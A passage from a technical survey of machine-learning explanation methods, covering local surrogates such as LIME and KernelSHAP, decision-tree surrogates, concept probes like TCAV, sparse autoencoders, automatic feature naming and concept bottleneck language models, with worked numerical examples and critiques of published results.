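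KernelSHAP gives an almost empty input as much weight as an almost complete one, so its weights have little to do with closeness to the original input. With 15 units, a pattern with only one unit missing or only one present counts about 1,700 times as much as a pattern with seven present. This weighting is suited to dividing the difference between the baseline and the prediction among the units. LIME with a narrow width is better for learning how the model responds to small changes.

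### Eight methods as one kind of fit

Han and colleagues show that methods with very different origins can all be described as fitting a linear formula g to the model around an input x. Each minimises an expected loss,

E[ℓ(f, g, x, ξ)],

where ξ is a random change to x and ℓ measures the mismatch between f and g. The methods differ in the changes they try and in whether they match the model's outputs or its gradients.

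| Method | Changes to the input | What the formula matches |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Units switched off, with closer patterns weighted more | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Units switched off, with the Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Patterns that single out one unit at a time | Outputs |
| C-LIME | Random noise added to the values | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Random noise added to the values | Gradients |
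| Plain gradient | Added noise that shrinks towards zero | Gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | All values multiplied by a random number from 0 to 1 | Gradients |
| Gradient × input | All values multiplied by a number just below 1 | Gradients |

Not every popular method fits the scheme. Grad-CAM, for example, does not.

Han and colleagues use this scheme to derive what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any formula of the chosen kind can achieve over all inputs. However accurate an explanation is in one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least d. They prove this by finding an input where the formula has a large error and constructing a neighbourhood that contains it.

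The running example shows why a linear formula can't avoid this. The interaction between "not" and "good", which adds or subtracts the outputs for the four phrases below, is −4 in the model and 0 in any formula a + bn + cg. The sizes of the four errors must therefore add up to at least 4, so at least one of them is 1 or more. Different fits put the error in different places:

| Text | Model | LIME, w = 1 | LIME, w = 1/4 | KernelSHAP |
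|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0 | 1 | 2.56 | 0 |
| not film | −1 | −2 | −1.64 | −3 |
| good film | 3 | 2 | 2.36 | 1 |
| not good film | −2 | −1 | −1.84 | −2 |

The theorem shows only that a simple formula can't match a complicated function everywhere, and the neighbourhood where it fails may contain no inputs that anyone cares about. Still, it means in practice that we can't ask for the best explanation without naming the changes the explanation has to predict.

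An experiment with real data supports this. Han and colleagues trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, then explained its predictions for 100 test cases. They altered the features that each method ranked lowest, which should barely change the prediction if the ranking is right. Which methods did best depended on how they altered the features. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input did best when they set the features to zero, while SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when they added random noise.

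Han and colleagues propose choosing among methods by checking whether the explanation of a linear model returns the model's coefficients. Suppose a model's output is 2 times the sugar content in grams, and a product contains 70 grams. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return 2. With a baseline of zero, the other five methods return 140, which Han and colleagues count as a failure for continuous data. That seems too strict, because a user may want to know either how much the output changes with each gram (2) or how much the sugar contributes in total (140).

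Their better argument against on/off changes is that a method comparing only two values of a feature can't detect how the output changes between them. If the output rises and falls like a wave and happens to be 0 at both values, the feature looks irrelevant.

### When the sample determines the coefficients

Sokol and Flach worked out exactly what a linear surrogate computes for tables with binned columns. Their analysis uses ordinary least squares, which is LIME without the closeness weights or the limit K. A unit is present in a sampled row if that row's value falls in the same bin as the explained row's value.

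Take two columns, sugar and fibre, and a formula with no intercept. Let a be the share of rows in the sugar bin that are also in the fibre bin, and b the share of rows in the fibre bin that are also in the sugar bin. Let Ȳ₁ and Ȳ₂ be the model's average outputs over the rows in the sugar bin and the fibre bin. The coefficients β₁ for sugar and β₂ for fibre are the solution of

β₁ + aβ₂ = Ȳ₁
bβ₁ + β₂ = Ȳ₂.

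So the explanation depends only on two averages and two ratios of counts. The position of the model's decision boundary within the bins affects the explanation only by changing the averages. As an example, Sokol and Flach bin the same data in two ways, one that follows the model's boundary and one that ignores it. After they add six rows to the sample for one binning, both binnings have ratios of ½ and ⅓. If the averages also match, the two explanations are identical.

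Whoever draws the sample can therefore change the explanation. Suppose a model outputs 1 when a row is in both bins and 0 otherwise, so it treats sugar and fibre alike. The table shows the coefficients for three samples that differ only in how many rows fall in each region.

| Rows in both bins | Sugar bin only | Fibre bin only | Sugar's coefficient | Fibre's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
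| 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.82 |

In the second sample, sugar looks nine times as important as fibre, and in the third it is the other way round. A company that wanted to play down one feature could do so without changing the model or the bins.

Adding an intercept weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. Sokol and Flach write that rows outside both bins can affect only the intercept, but their formula supports this only for a fit without an intercept. In the second sample, a formula with an intercept gives sugar and fibre coefficients of 1 each. Adding one row outside both bins changes them to 0.9 and 0.5.

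The problem is worse when the bins don't match the model. The model in the earlier example outputs 1 for at least 60 grams of sugar. The product being explained contains 70 grams, and its bin runs from 40 to 80. If the simple model has an intercept, the coefficient is the average output inside the bin minus the average output outside it. If 80 per cent of the sampled rows inside the bin and 20 per cent of those outside it have at least 60 grams, the coefficient is 0.6. Swapping the two percentages gives −0.6. Anyone who reports such coefficients should also report how they drew the sample and how many rows fell in each region.

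### Trees as surrogates

Sokol and Flach recommend decision trees as an alternative. A tree can learn its own bins and represent interactions that a linear formula has to average away. For instance, in the running example, with all the phrases weighted equally, a regression tree first splits on "not", because that separates the outputs best, and then on "good".

| Surrogate | What it predicts | Mean squared error |
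|---|---|---|
| Linear formula | 1 − 3n + g | 1 |
| Tree with two leaves | −1.5 with "not", 1.5 without it | 1.25 |
| Tree with three leaves | −1.5 with "not"; otherwise 3 with "good" and 0 without it | 0.125 |
| Tree with four leaves | The model's exact output for every phrase | 0 |

The smallest tree is worse than the linear formula, but the tree with three leaves is eight times better. It still doesn't show that "good" lowers the rating after "not", which appears only in the fourth leaf. A reader can also follow the full tree's branches to see that the rating would have been 3 without "not" and −1 without "good", which coefficients can't show.

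The same two researchers developed this idea in *LIMEtree* (2020), and the published version, *LIMETREE* (2025), describes the method in detail. The method keeps LIME's units and closeness weights, but fits one tree to the probabilities of several classes at once. LIME explains each class separately, and those explanations may be inconsistent with each other. If a class has a probability of 0.4, it could be the model's first choice or come second to a class with 0.55, and an explanation of that class alone doesn't show which. Every leaf of the tree lists the probabilities of all the explained classes, so a reader can see which units change the model's answer from one class to another.

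The algorithm adds splits until the weighted error falls below a user-set limit. It measures complexity by the tree's depth divided by the number of units d, or by its number of leaves divided by the maximum of 2ᵈ. *LIMETREE* can guarantee a perfect match with the model under certain conditions. The simplest case is a tree with a leaf for every pattern, like the four-leaf tree above, which needs no split for "film" because that unit has no effect. If ten units all matter, such a tree has 1,024 leaves, too many for anyone to read. A model that adds up ten separate effects would need all of those leaves, while a linear formula describes it exactly with ten coefficients and an intercept. Trees are therefore better when a few units interact strongly, and linear formulas are better when many units act mostly independently.

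### Giving existing explainers concepts as units

LIME's fitting step works with any units that can be switched on and off. *Beyond Attribution* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) replaces words and superpixels with concepts, such as an object in a photo or a topic in a review. Its framework, UnCLE, extracts a list of concepts from the input. For each pattern of present and absent concepts, it then has a language model rewrite the text or an image generator edit the photo to match. The rest of the original explainer is unchanged.

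Liu and colleagues applied UnCLE to LIME, KernelSHAP and two explainers that produce rules, Anchors and LORE. Anchors searches for conditions that are enough to keep the model's answer the same. LORE fits a decision tree and extracts from it both conditions of this kind and changes that would alter the answer.

The method depends on the generative model following instructions. To test this, Liu and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for ten altered versions of each of 1,000 sentences, 250 from each of four datasets, and used other models to check whether the requested concepts were present or absent. Between 94.7 and 98.1 per cent of the versions met the requirements, as did 98.1 per cent of the edited photos. The check covers only the listed concepts. A rewrite that removes praise for the acting may also make a review shorter or less enthusiastic, and the surrogate would attribute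 the effect of those changes to the acting.

To test the scores, Liu and colleagues masked the highest-scoring units and measured how far the probability of the model's answer fell. Averaged over text, image and mixed tasks, the fall was 16.4 percentage points larger with UnCLE's version of LIME than with the ordinary one, and 15.1 points larger for KernelSHAP. For the two rule-based explainers they measured *coverage*, the share of altered inputs to which a rule applies, and *precision*, how often the rule is right when it applies. The results for Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers yes-or-no questions about pictures, are typical of the direction of the change:

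| Explainer | Measure | Ordinary units | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Average fall in probability | 24.5% | 40.7% |
| KernelSHAP | Average fall in probability | 31.6% | 39.8% |
| Anchors | Coverage | 10.5% | 21.8% |
| Anchors | Precision | 75.4% | 93.1% |
| LORE | Coverage | 8.5% | 21.8% |
| LORE | Precision | 64.7% | 73.2% |

These comparisons altered inputs the same way the ordinary explainers do, which should have favoured the ordinary versions, so the improvement is probably real. Its size is less certain because the test masks a percentage of the units, and one unit can cover far more of a photo than a superpixel does, as with MorphoSHAP's shapes.

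Liu and colleagues also compared UnCLE with four methods designed for concepts from the start, testing how well each predicted whether the model would keep its answer after a change to the concepts. For one image network on ImageNet photos, UnCLE's version of KernelSHAP was right 88.1 per cent of the time, compared with 82.7 per cent for the better of the two rival methods. Combining UnCLE's scores and rules raised UnCLE's accuracy to 92.4 per cent. This time the test inputs were concept-level changes, which UnCLE also fits its explanations to, and Han and colleagues' results suggest that this gave it an advantage.

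In a user study, 18 graduate students saw a photo, the model's prediction and an explanation, and then predicted the model's behaviour on five altered photos. The explanation was either a rule from UnCLE or a set of concept scores from a method called EAC. When students expected the label to stay the same, they were right 72.0 per cent of the time with rules and 63.9 per cent with scores. When they expected it to change, they were right 97.0 per cent of the time with rules and 82.8 per cent with scores. The results suggest that people predict a model's answers better with a rule than with a list of scores. Both kinds of explanation used concepts, so the study gives little evidence on whether concepts help people more than superpixels do.

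UnCLE is also slower, because it calls a generative model for every altered input. When Liu and colleagues gave each method the same running time, UnCLE sometimes did worse than the other methods if that time was very short, but it did better than them when the time was longer.

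## Finding concepts inside a model

UnCLE scores concepts that come from the input, so a generative model has to remove them by rewriting or repainting that input. Other methods look for concepts in the model's own activations. They split the model at a chosen layer into two parts, called f₁ and f₂ earlier. Kůr and colleagues call these parts h and g, so f(x) = g(h(x)), and g is the *head*. (This h is unrelated to the mapping back hₓ.) The activations z = h(x) are often hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the task is to find properties in them that a person can name.

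### Concepts, representations and presence

A concept is a function c of the input x. "Striped", for example, might give 1 for a zebra, 0 for a cow and 0.4 for a faintly marked cat. This function exists whether or not a classifier has learned anything about stripes. To find the concept in the model, a researcher needs a second function, e, that approximates c from the model's activations h(x), so that e(h(x)) ≈ c(x).

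Kůr and colleagues build e in two steps,

e(z) = σ(π(z)).

The *probe* π reads the concept's representation out of the activations, and σ turns that representation into a degree of presence. The representation can hold much more information than the degree. ICE, a 2021 method, represents a concept as a map with one number for each position in the image, or 49 numbers on a 7 × 7 grid. Two photos can have the same degree of "striped" but quite different maps. If the head receives the map, it can use the position of the stripes, which an explanation that lists only "striped: 0.8" leaves out.

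### Learning a concept from examples

TCAV starts with two sets of examples chosen by the user, such as images with stripes and images without. It runs both sets through h and fits a linear classifier to the activations:

π(z) = w · z + β, with the concept present if π(z) > 0.

The vector w is the *concept activation vector*. It is perpendicular to the boundary between the two sets and points towards the side where the concept is present. TCAV uses it to measure how sensitive a class is to the concept.

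This only works well if a flat boundary can separate the two sets. Crabbé and van der Schaar, in *Concept Activation Regions* (2022), explain why that may fail even in an accurate model. For example, a classifier that recognises tigers, zebras, lions and cows might have two neurons in its last layer that place the animals at the corners of a square: tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A straight line can cut off any one corner, so a linear head can tell all four animals apart. But no line separates the striped animals, tigers and zebras, from the lions and cows. The best line gets three of the four right. The activations still determine which animals have stripes, because the product of the two coordinates is 1 for striped animals and −1 for the others. A linear probe can't represent this product, just as a linear surrogate couldn't represent the interaction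 between "not" and "good".

Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the vector with a region, which can consist of separate patches. They define a concept's density at a point z as

ρ(z) = (average of κ(z, z⁺)) − (average of κ(z, z⁻)),

where z⁺ runs over the activations of the positive examples, z⁻ runs over those of the negative ones, and κ is a number that grows as two points get closer. The density is positive where positive examples are more concentrated. In the square, that means one patch around the tigers and another around the zebras. To avoid comparing each new point with every example, they fit a support vector classifier, which draws a similar curved boundary using only some of the examples.

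Crabbé and van der Schaar compared probes with flat and curved boundaries on networks that classify handwritten digits, heartbeats and photos of birds. Each concept had 200 positive and 200 negative examples, and a balanced test set of 100. The curved boundaries were clearly more accurate, especially in the later layers. The researchers' explanation is that early layers have so many dimensions that a flat boundary can fairly easily separate any few hundred examples. A probe can therefore separate the examples it was trained on without having found the concept. To test for this, they compared each probe with probes fitted to shuffled labels, and some concepts failed the check in two earlier layers of the bird network.

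Their second comparison is less convincing. For each class and concept, they computed the share of images whose activations fall in the concept's region and compared it with the share that show the concept according to human labels. The correlations were 1.00, 0.99 and 0.86 on the three datasets, against 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for TCAV's scores. But TCAV's score measures how often a class becomes more probable as the activations move along the concept vector, so there is no reason to expect it to match how common the concept is. For example, nearly all crows have two legs, but a classifier could ignore legs when recognising crows.

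Neither probe shows that the model uses the concept. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* points out that a probe can be perfectly accurate even if the model ignores the concept, and cites experiments in which linear probes recovered information from randomised embeddings. The objection applies to the most striking result in Crabbé and van der Schaar's paper. They trained a network on the records of 171,942 men to predict death from prostate cancer, and probes recovered the doctors' five-level grading system from its activations with 90 to 100 per cent accuracy. They conclude that the network had discovered the grades by itself. However, doctors compute the grade from two Gleason scores, and the network receives both as inputs. A probe could also recover the grade from a layer that only passed the scores on. Fitting the same probe to the raw inputs would show how much the network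 had added.

### Discovering concepts without labels

Probes find only the concepts that someone thought to look for. Discovery methods search the activations for recurring patterns and leave the naming until later. Fel and colleagues showed that several of them solve the same problem, known as *dictionary learning*. Put the activations of n images into a table A with one row per image. Then look for k directions, the columns of a table V, and for coordinates U that rebuild A from them as closely as possible:

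minimise ‖A − UVᵀ‖²,

the sum of the squared differences between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. V is the dictionary, and each direction in it is a candidate concept. A row of U lists how much of each concept one image contains. The methods differ in what they allow U and V to be.

*K-means* requires each row of U to contain one 1 and zeros elsewhere, so each image has exactly one concept and each direction is the average of a cluster. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) requires the directions to be at right angles to each other and the coordinates to be uncorrelated. *Non-negative matrix factorisation* (NMF) allows no negative numbers in either table, so concepts can add to an image but not cancel each other.

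An invented layer with two neurons shows how much this matters. A photo with stripes produces the activations (3, 1), a photo with grass produces (1, 3), and a photo with both produces their sum, (4, 4). With k = 2, the methods find these dictionaries:

| Method | Directions | Stripes | Grass | Both | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | (2, 2) and (4, 4) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 4 |
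| PCA | (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) | 2.83, 1.41 | 2.83, −1.41 | 5.66, 0 | 0 |
| NMF, first solution | (3, 1) and (1, 3) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| NMF, second solution | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 4, 4 | 0 |

K-means puts stripes and grass in the same cluster, because those two photos are closest together. PCA rebuilds the activations perfectly, but its first direction mixes the two concepts and its second contrasts them. The first NMF solution is the one a person would want, but the second, which just returns the two neurons, fits equally well and also satisfies the constraint.

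Fel and colleagues describe similar strengths and weaknesses in real networks. K-means can't represent an image that combines concepts. PCA has the lowest possible reconstruction error for a given k, but it can rebuild negative activations in a layer that never produces them. It also looks for variation, so it may overlook a dog's head if every image in the class shows one. They measured these properties on ten classes of ImageNet photos. For the last layer of ResNet-50, the averages were:

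| Method | Relative reconstruction error | Share of coordinates equal to zero | Change in directions between subsets of the data | Distance from real activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.29 |

Fel and colleagues chose NMF as the best compromise, which seems reasonable for images that contain several things. But NMF did not come first outright on any of these four measures, and none of them tests whether a person would recognise the concepts.

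### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder fits the same scheme, as Kůr and colleagues note, once the rebuilt activations may include a constant. Its dictionary is usually much larger than the number of neurons, and it computes the coordinates in a single step. For activations z, feature i has the value

aᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · (z − b) + cᵢ),

and the reconstruction is

ẑ = b + Σ aᵢdᵢ.

The *encoder* weights wᵢ and the constant cᵢ determine when the feature is active, and the feature then adds the *decoder* direction dᵢ to the activations. Training reduces the reconstruction error while keeping few features active, either by penalizing the sum of the aᵢ or by keeping only the largest aᵢ.

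A sparsity penalty breaks the tie in the invented example. If all directions have length 1, the coordinates for the three photos add up to about 12.6 in the first NMF solution and 16 in the second, so the penalty is lower for stripes and grass than for the two raw neurons. But a sparse autoencoder can also add a third direction along (4, 4), used only for photos with both. This lowers the total to about 12.0, and each photo needs just one feature. A photo with both then activates only a "stripes on grass" feature, not the separate features for stripes and for grass. Whether that is a useful unit depends on the question, as it did for "negated praise" in the film review. A user who asks how much stripes mattered would have to know to check both the stripes feature and the "stripes on grass" feature.

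The set of features found is also not unique. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites 2026 work by Korznikov and colleagues in which different random seeds produced different features, and autoencoders with random components matched fully trained ones on some common tests. A plausible-looking feature is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it in its computation.

### How features get names, and how naming fails

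A discovered concept starts as a numbered direction. To describe it with ICE, a person looks at the images where the concept is strongest, with the relevant regions highlighted, and writes down what they have in common. A person can manage this for 20 concepts but not for 100,000.

One automatic approach chooses names for neurons from a list. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, look for the combination of concepts, such as "(cat and white) or dog", that best matches where a neuron is active in a set of images. They measure the match by *intersection over union*, which is the area that the neuron and the named things share divided by the area that at least one of them covers. If each covers 100 pixels and they share 15, the value is 15/185, or about 0.08.

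A neuron's name can match its activity only loosely. La Rosa and Gilpin named 512 neurons in a network that classifies scenes. They gave each neuron a separate name for each of five activation ranges, with up to three concepts per name. In the highest range, the best names had an average overlap of 0.07 when people had outlined the concepts and 0.08 when a segmentation model had. With the segmentation model, only about 21 per cent of the area where the neurons were active lay on the named things. Part of the mismatch is unavoidable, because the method has to stretch a coarse grid of activations to the size of the photo. Still, a reader who sees only the words "cat or dog" would assume a much closer fit, so the name needs its overlap printed beside it.

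The search also returns the best name on the list even if the right one is missing. For example, it will label a neuron that responds to ears "dog" if the list contains animals but no body parts. This happens in practice because few datasets have outlines for every object, and those that do cover a limited set of concepts. To address this, La Rosa and Gilpin let users write their own lists, at several levels of detail, and use a segmentation model to draw the outlines. Users can then add concepts and run the search again. They are no longer limited to concepts that someone has already annotated, but the names depend on what the segmentation model can recognise.

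For language models, researchers usually have another language model write the name. It reads passages in which a feature is strongly active and describes what they share. A second model, the judge, then uses the description to predict how active the feature is on new passages. The accuracy of these predictions is the *automatic interpretation score*.

The choice of new passages can make the score meaningless. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles, and is active on one token in 10,000. A test of 1,000 random tokens has a 90 per cent chance of containing no active ones. In that case, the description "mentions of Socrates" gets a perfect score, as would almost any other description of something rare, because the judge correctly predicts "inactive" for every token.

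Their alternative, DAME, sorts passages into three groups by how active the feature is, picks one from each, and asks the judge to rank them by activity. A random guess is right one time in six. To test the method, Zhang and Wang made 80 artificial features and gave each a correct description and one that swapped strong and medium activation. DAME scored the correct description higher for all 80. A method that predicts the size of the activation did so for 67, and methods that only predict whether the feature is active did so for at most 22.

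A high score on such a test means that the description predicts the feature's activity better than chance on that kind of text. The description may still be incomplete, and another pair of language models might give a different score. A low score could mean that the feature mixes several concepts or that the first model described it badly. Neither score shows whether later layers of the model use the feature, because the test doesn't involve changing the feature and observing the output.

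### Whether the features make good units

An explanation needs a whole set of good features. Zhang and Wang call the ideal set a basis of *atomic interpretable units*, which can be scored directly without further splitting. The token "Socrates" in the syllogism is not such a unit because it stands for several concepts at once. They derive four criteria from a one-to-one match between concepts and units, and add a fifth because people can't read long lists.

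| Criterion | Meaning | Consequence for an explanation if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | One unit per concept | Several units share the credit for one concept |
| Completeness | Every concept has a unit | Part of the output has no explanation |
| Monosemanticity | One concept per unit | A score has several possible readings |
| No dead units | Every unit stands for something | The dictionary contains units that never matter |
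| Per-input sparsity | Few units active on each input | The list is too long to read |

Choosing the dictionary's size means trading these criteria off against each other. If there are too few features, some concepts have no unit or share one, and if there are too many, the extra features are dead or duplicate others. Nobody knows the right number for a real language model.

Existing benchmarks measure many of these properties without a common goal. SAEBench, which Karvonen and colleagues published in 2025, has eight measures covering reconstruction, concept detection, interpretability and the separation of concepts. One of its main findings, according to Kůr and colleagues, is that a sparse autoencoder can improve on the usual technical measures without becoming more useful for practical tasks. Zhang and Wang's own complaint is about averaging. Most evaluations count every feature equally,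 although a few features account for much of the activity. They define a feature's *dominance* on an input as its share of the total activation,

ρᵢ(x) = aᵢ / Σ aⱼ.

In dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 features, the ten most frequently active features accounted for a median of 7.8 per cent of the activation on each input, and over 30 per cent in some dictionaries.

Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 sparse autoencoders of seven types, sampling over 28,000 features. They divided each autoencoder's features into quarters by average dominance. The judge put the passages in the right order 61.8 per cent of the time for the most dominant quarter and 64.1 per cent for the rest. The gap is small and was absent in 35 per cent of the autoencoders. It was largest in two types that keep a fixed number of features active (5.9 and 5.1 points). Two other types had no significant gap, possibly because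 their settings left many more features active. But the gap persisted when Zhang and Wang compared features that were active equally often, and when they used longer descriptions and other language models. In a separate test on 210 small autoencoders with known concepts, which needed no language model as a judge, dominant features were also more likely to mix concepts.

The evidence of redundancy is stronger. Zhang and Wang counted two features as near-duplicates if the cosine similarity of their decoder directions was at least 0.7, where 1 means identical directions. They compared decoder directions because these determine what a feature adds to the activations, while the encoder determines only when the feature adds it. In the median autoencoder, the most dominant quarter of features had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates per feature as the average.

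Two autoencoder features can look like separate concepts because they are rarely active together, yet have nearly the same effect on the model's output. Zhang and Wang call this *feature sharding*. In an autoencoder for the small language model Pythia-160M, one feature was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". The first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they coincided only 7 times. Zhang and Wang then added each feature's direction to the model's activations in places where neither was naturally active. Both directions made the word "aim" more likely, by 0.56 and 0.61 on the logit scale, and their effects on the output were very similar in general. An explanation would therefore credit one feature in some sentences and the other in the rest for nearly the same effect.

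Their paper describes dominant features as those that contribute most to the model's computation, but dominance only measures how active a feature is. A very active feature can have little effect on a particular output. For someone explaining one prediction, the features to check for mixed meanings and near-duplicates are those with the highest importance scores for that prediction, which may not be the dominant ones.

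### Models trained to predict through concepts

All these discovery methods find concepts before naming them, and the naming may fail. With *concept bottleneck models*, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, people instead choose the concepts first and label the training examples with them. The model then learns to predict the concepts from the input and the answer from the concepts. In the notation of Kůr and colleagues, h(x) is a list of concept values between 0 and 1, and it is the head's only input.

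This guarantees that the prediction depends on the concept values, but not that each name accurately describes its value. A value called "sports" can also carry information about gender if that helps the model predict the answer, a problem known as *concept leakage*. The score for "sports" would then correctly measure the effect of changing the value, but the name would describe only part of what changed. Later *concept embedding models*, designed to recover lost accuracy, give the head a vector for each concept instead of a single number, which leaves more room for information not covered by the concept's name.

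*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* applies the idea to a language model with 8 billion parameters, Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs. The paper sets two main conditions for a faithful explanation. *Agreement* requires that the scores predict what happens when someone edits a unit:

|Δℓ − Δℓ̂| ≤ ξ,

where Δℓ is the observed change in the output logit, Δℓ̂ is the change calculated from the scores alone, and ξ is a tolerance. *Validity* requires that the edit produce a state of a kind the model met in training. Painting black squares over a flatworm fails this condition for an ordinary image network. Three further conditions make up the paper's definition of an *inherently interpretable* model: the units must be part of the computation, their descriptions must be accurate, and together they must account for a stated share of the output.

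Steerling-8B satisfies validity when the units are words. It was trained to fill in masked tokens, so replacing a word with the mask is a fair way to remove it. The paper scores words with Integrated Gradients, using the mask as the baseline, and states that the path from the mask to the word consists of states the model was trained on. This is true only of the path's two ends, because training included masks and words but no embeddings between them.

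For concepts, the model splits the activations before its last step into three parts,

z = k + u + ε.

The part k is a sum of directions for named concepts, each multiplied by how present the concept is. The part u is a similar sum for concepts the model learned without names, which are three times as numerous as the named ones. The remainder is ε. The last step is linear, so each logit is exactly the sum of the contributions from the concepts and the remainder. Raising one concept's presence by δ while everything else stays fixed therefore changes the logit by exactly δ times the effect of that concept's direction, which satisfies agreement with ξ = 0.

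The sum is always exact, even if the concepts are useless, because the remainder ε is defined as z minus the other two parts. A sparse autoencoder fitted to any model also gives an exact sum if its reconstruction error counts as a unit. Steerling-8B differs in its training, which randomly dropped the remainder so that the model had to rely on the concepts, and penalised overlap between the named and unnamed parts.

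The names came from a separate project. A language model attached short tags to 44 million passages. Guide Labs grouped the 14 million distinct tags into clusters, had the same model name the clusters, and merged near-duplicates, which left more than 33,000 concepts. A smaller model then labelled the whole training text of 1.5 trillion tokens. To check the concepts, Guide Labs showed people lists of words that were unusually common in each concept's passages. Nine people named 100 of these lists, and judged that the words formed a recognisable concept 55 per cent of the time and did not 17 per cent of the time. In a second stage, eight people rated competing names for 34 of the concepts from 1 to 5 without knowing where the names came from. The language model's names averaged 3.98, names written by people averaged 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts averaged 2.72 or less. So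 the language model's names suit the passages well, at least in this small sample. In a separate test of what the trained model's directions encode, a language model compared each concept's name with the words its direction made most likely, and rated the match 3.77 out of 5 on average.

Before instruction tuning, concepts supplied 87.6 per cent of the total size of the contributions to the logits, which is the paper's measure of how much of the output they explain. This includes the unnamed concepts, which, like the features of a sparse autoencoder, a person can't read until someone interprets them. A model could therefore score 100 per cent without using any named concepts. Guide Labs also notes that removing the remainder would automatically raise the figure to 100 per cent, but it kept the remainder because the model performed worse without it.

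After the main training run, Guide Labs tried to steer the model by adding a concept's direction to its activations in earlier layers. For about a third of the concepts tested, the model's own measure of the concept stayed near zero, however strongly the direction was added. The researchers concluded that the model had not learned to respond to such edits because its training had not included any. They then added short training phases with injected concepts. Steering improved from 1.02 to 1.15 on a score from 0 to 2 that combines how clearly the text expressed the concept with how well it read. Asking for the concept in the prompt had already scored 1.16 before the extra training.

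It is still uncertain how much the concepts reduce a model's capability. Guide Labs trained small models with and without them, over a thousandfold range of computing power, and found a small, fixed difference in how performance scales. The concept module makes up about 89 per cent of the parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter backbone but only 4 per cent at 8 billion, so the smallest models are a poor guide to large ones. Guide Labs made this direct comparison only for the smaller models. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 per cent on seven benchmarks, compared with 57.8 per cent for six other open models of similar size. After instruction tuning the gap was larger, with Steerling-8B averaging 33.6 per cent on six benchmarks and five other models averaging 45.4 per cent. The other models had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, and Steerling-8B's main training data contained little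 mathematics or code, so the gap can't be attributed to the concepts alone.

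## Scoring concepts and bounding the error

A discovery method, like a probe, may find a concept that the model doesn't use. Fel and colleagues give the example of grass in a photo of a St Bernard. The activations may record the grass clearly, even though the classifier would recognise the dog just as well without it. A score for "grass" therefore has to measure the concept's effect in the head g.

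### The TCAV score

TCAV moves an input's activations slightly towards the concept and checks whether the class's logit rises. If w is the concept vector, scaled to length 1, the sensitivity on input x is

S(x) = ∇g(h(x)) · w,

the rate at which the logit changes as the activations move along w. The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs for which S(x) is positive. If moving towards "striped" raises the zebra logit for 80 out of 100 zebra photos, the score is 0.8.

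Even a random set of images produces a vector, so the method needs a check against chance. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* recommends fitting the vector many times, typically 500, against a new batch of random images each time. A t-test then determines whether the average score differs from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes the check as a comparison with the scores of random vectors.

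Passing this test doesn't make a concept important. If the scores from 500 runs have a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 passes easily, although the concept raises the output barely more often than it lowers it. An important concept can also fail. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model whose output depends on an "exclusive or" of concepts. With two concepts, the output is a₁ + a₂ − 2a₁a₂, which is 1 if exactly one is present. The derivative with respect to a₁ is 1 − 2a₂, which is 1 when the second concept is absent and −1 when it is present. If the class contains both kinds of input equally often, the first concept's TCAV score is 0.5, the same as for an irrelevant concept.

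The score also ignores the size of S(x), as *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* acknowledges. This matters most at the last layer, where the head is linear and its gradient is the same for every input. TCAV can then only be 0 or 1, so a concept with a tiny positive effect gets the same score as one that decides the prediction. A small change in the concept vector can also flip a weak concept's score between 0 and 1. *α-TCAV* (2026) traces the score's sometimes large variance to the hard cut-off at zero, and finds that averaging over several concept vectors takes more computation and makes the scores underconfident.

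Choosing an earlier layer brings other problems that a single TCAV score does not reveal. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, point out that gradients get noisier further from the output. According to *Explaining Explainability*, concept vectors can also be inconsistent between layers, mixed up with other concepts, and dependent on where in the image the concept appears.

### Changing a concept and rebuilding the activations

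Discovery methods allow a more direct measurement, because they can change a concept and rebuild the activations. An encoder E turns the activations h(x) into concept activations a = (a₁, …, aₖ), and a decoder D turns those back into ordinary activations. The head then computes an output from them:

γ(a) = g(D(a)).

Kůr and colleagues call γ the decoded head. The whole chain, from the input through the concepts to γ, is the *reconstructed predictor*, f_A. Let b be the output when every concept activation is zero. Three simple rules for scoring concept i are:

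- **Insertion** starts from zero and adds the concept: φᵢ = γ(only aᵢ) − b.
- **Occlusion** starts from the full set and removes it: φᵢ = γ(a) − γ(a with aᵢ = 0).
- **Gradient-times-input** multiplies the concept's activation by the slope of the output: φᵢ = aᵢ · ∂γ/∂aᵢ.

Suppose the decoded head is 0.5 + 2a₁ − a₂, and an input has concept activations a₁ = 1.5 and a₂ = 1. All three rules give the first concept a score of 3 and the second a score of −1. Adding these scores to the baseline of 0.5 gives 2.5, the output of the reconstructed predictor.

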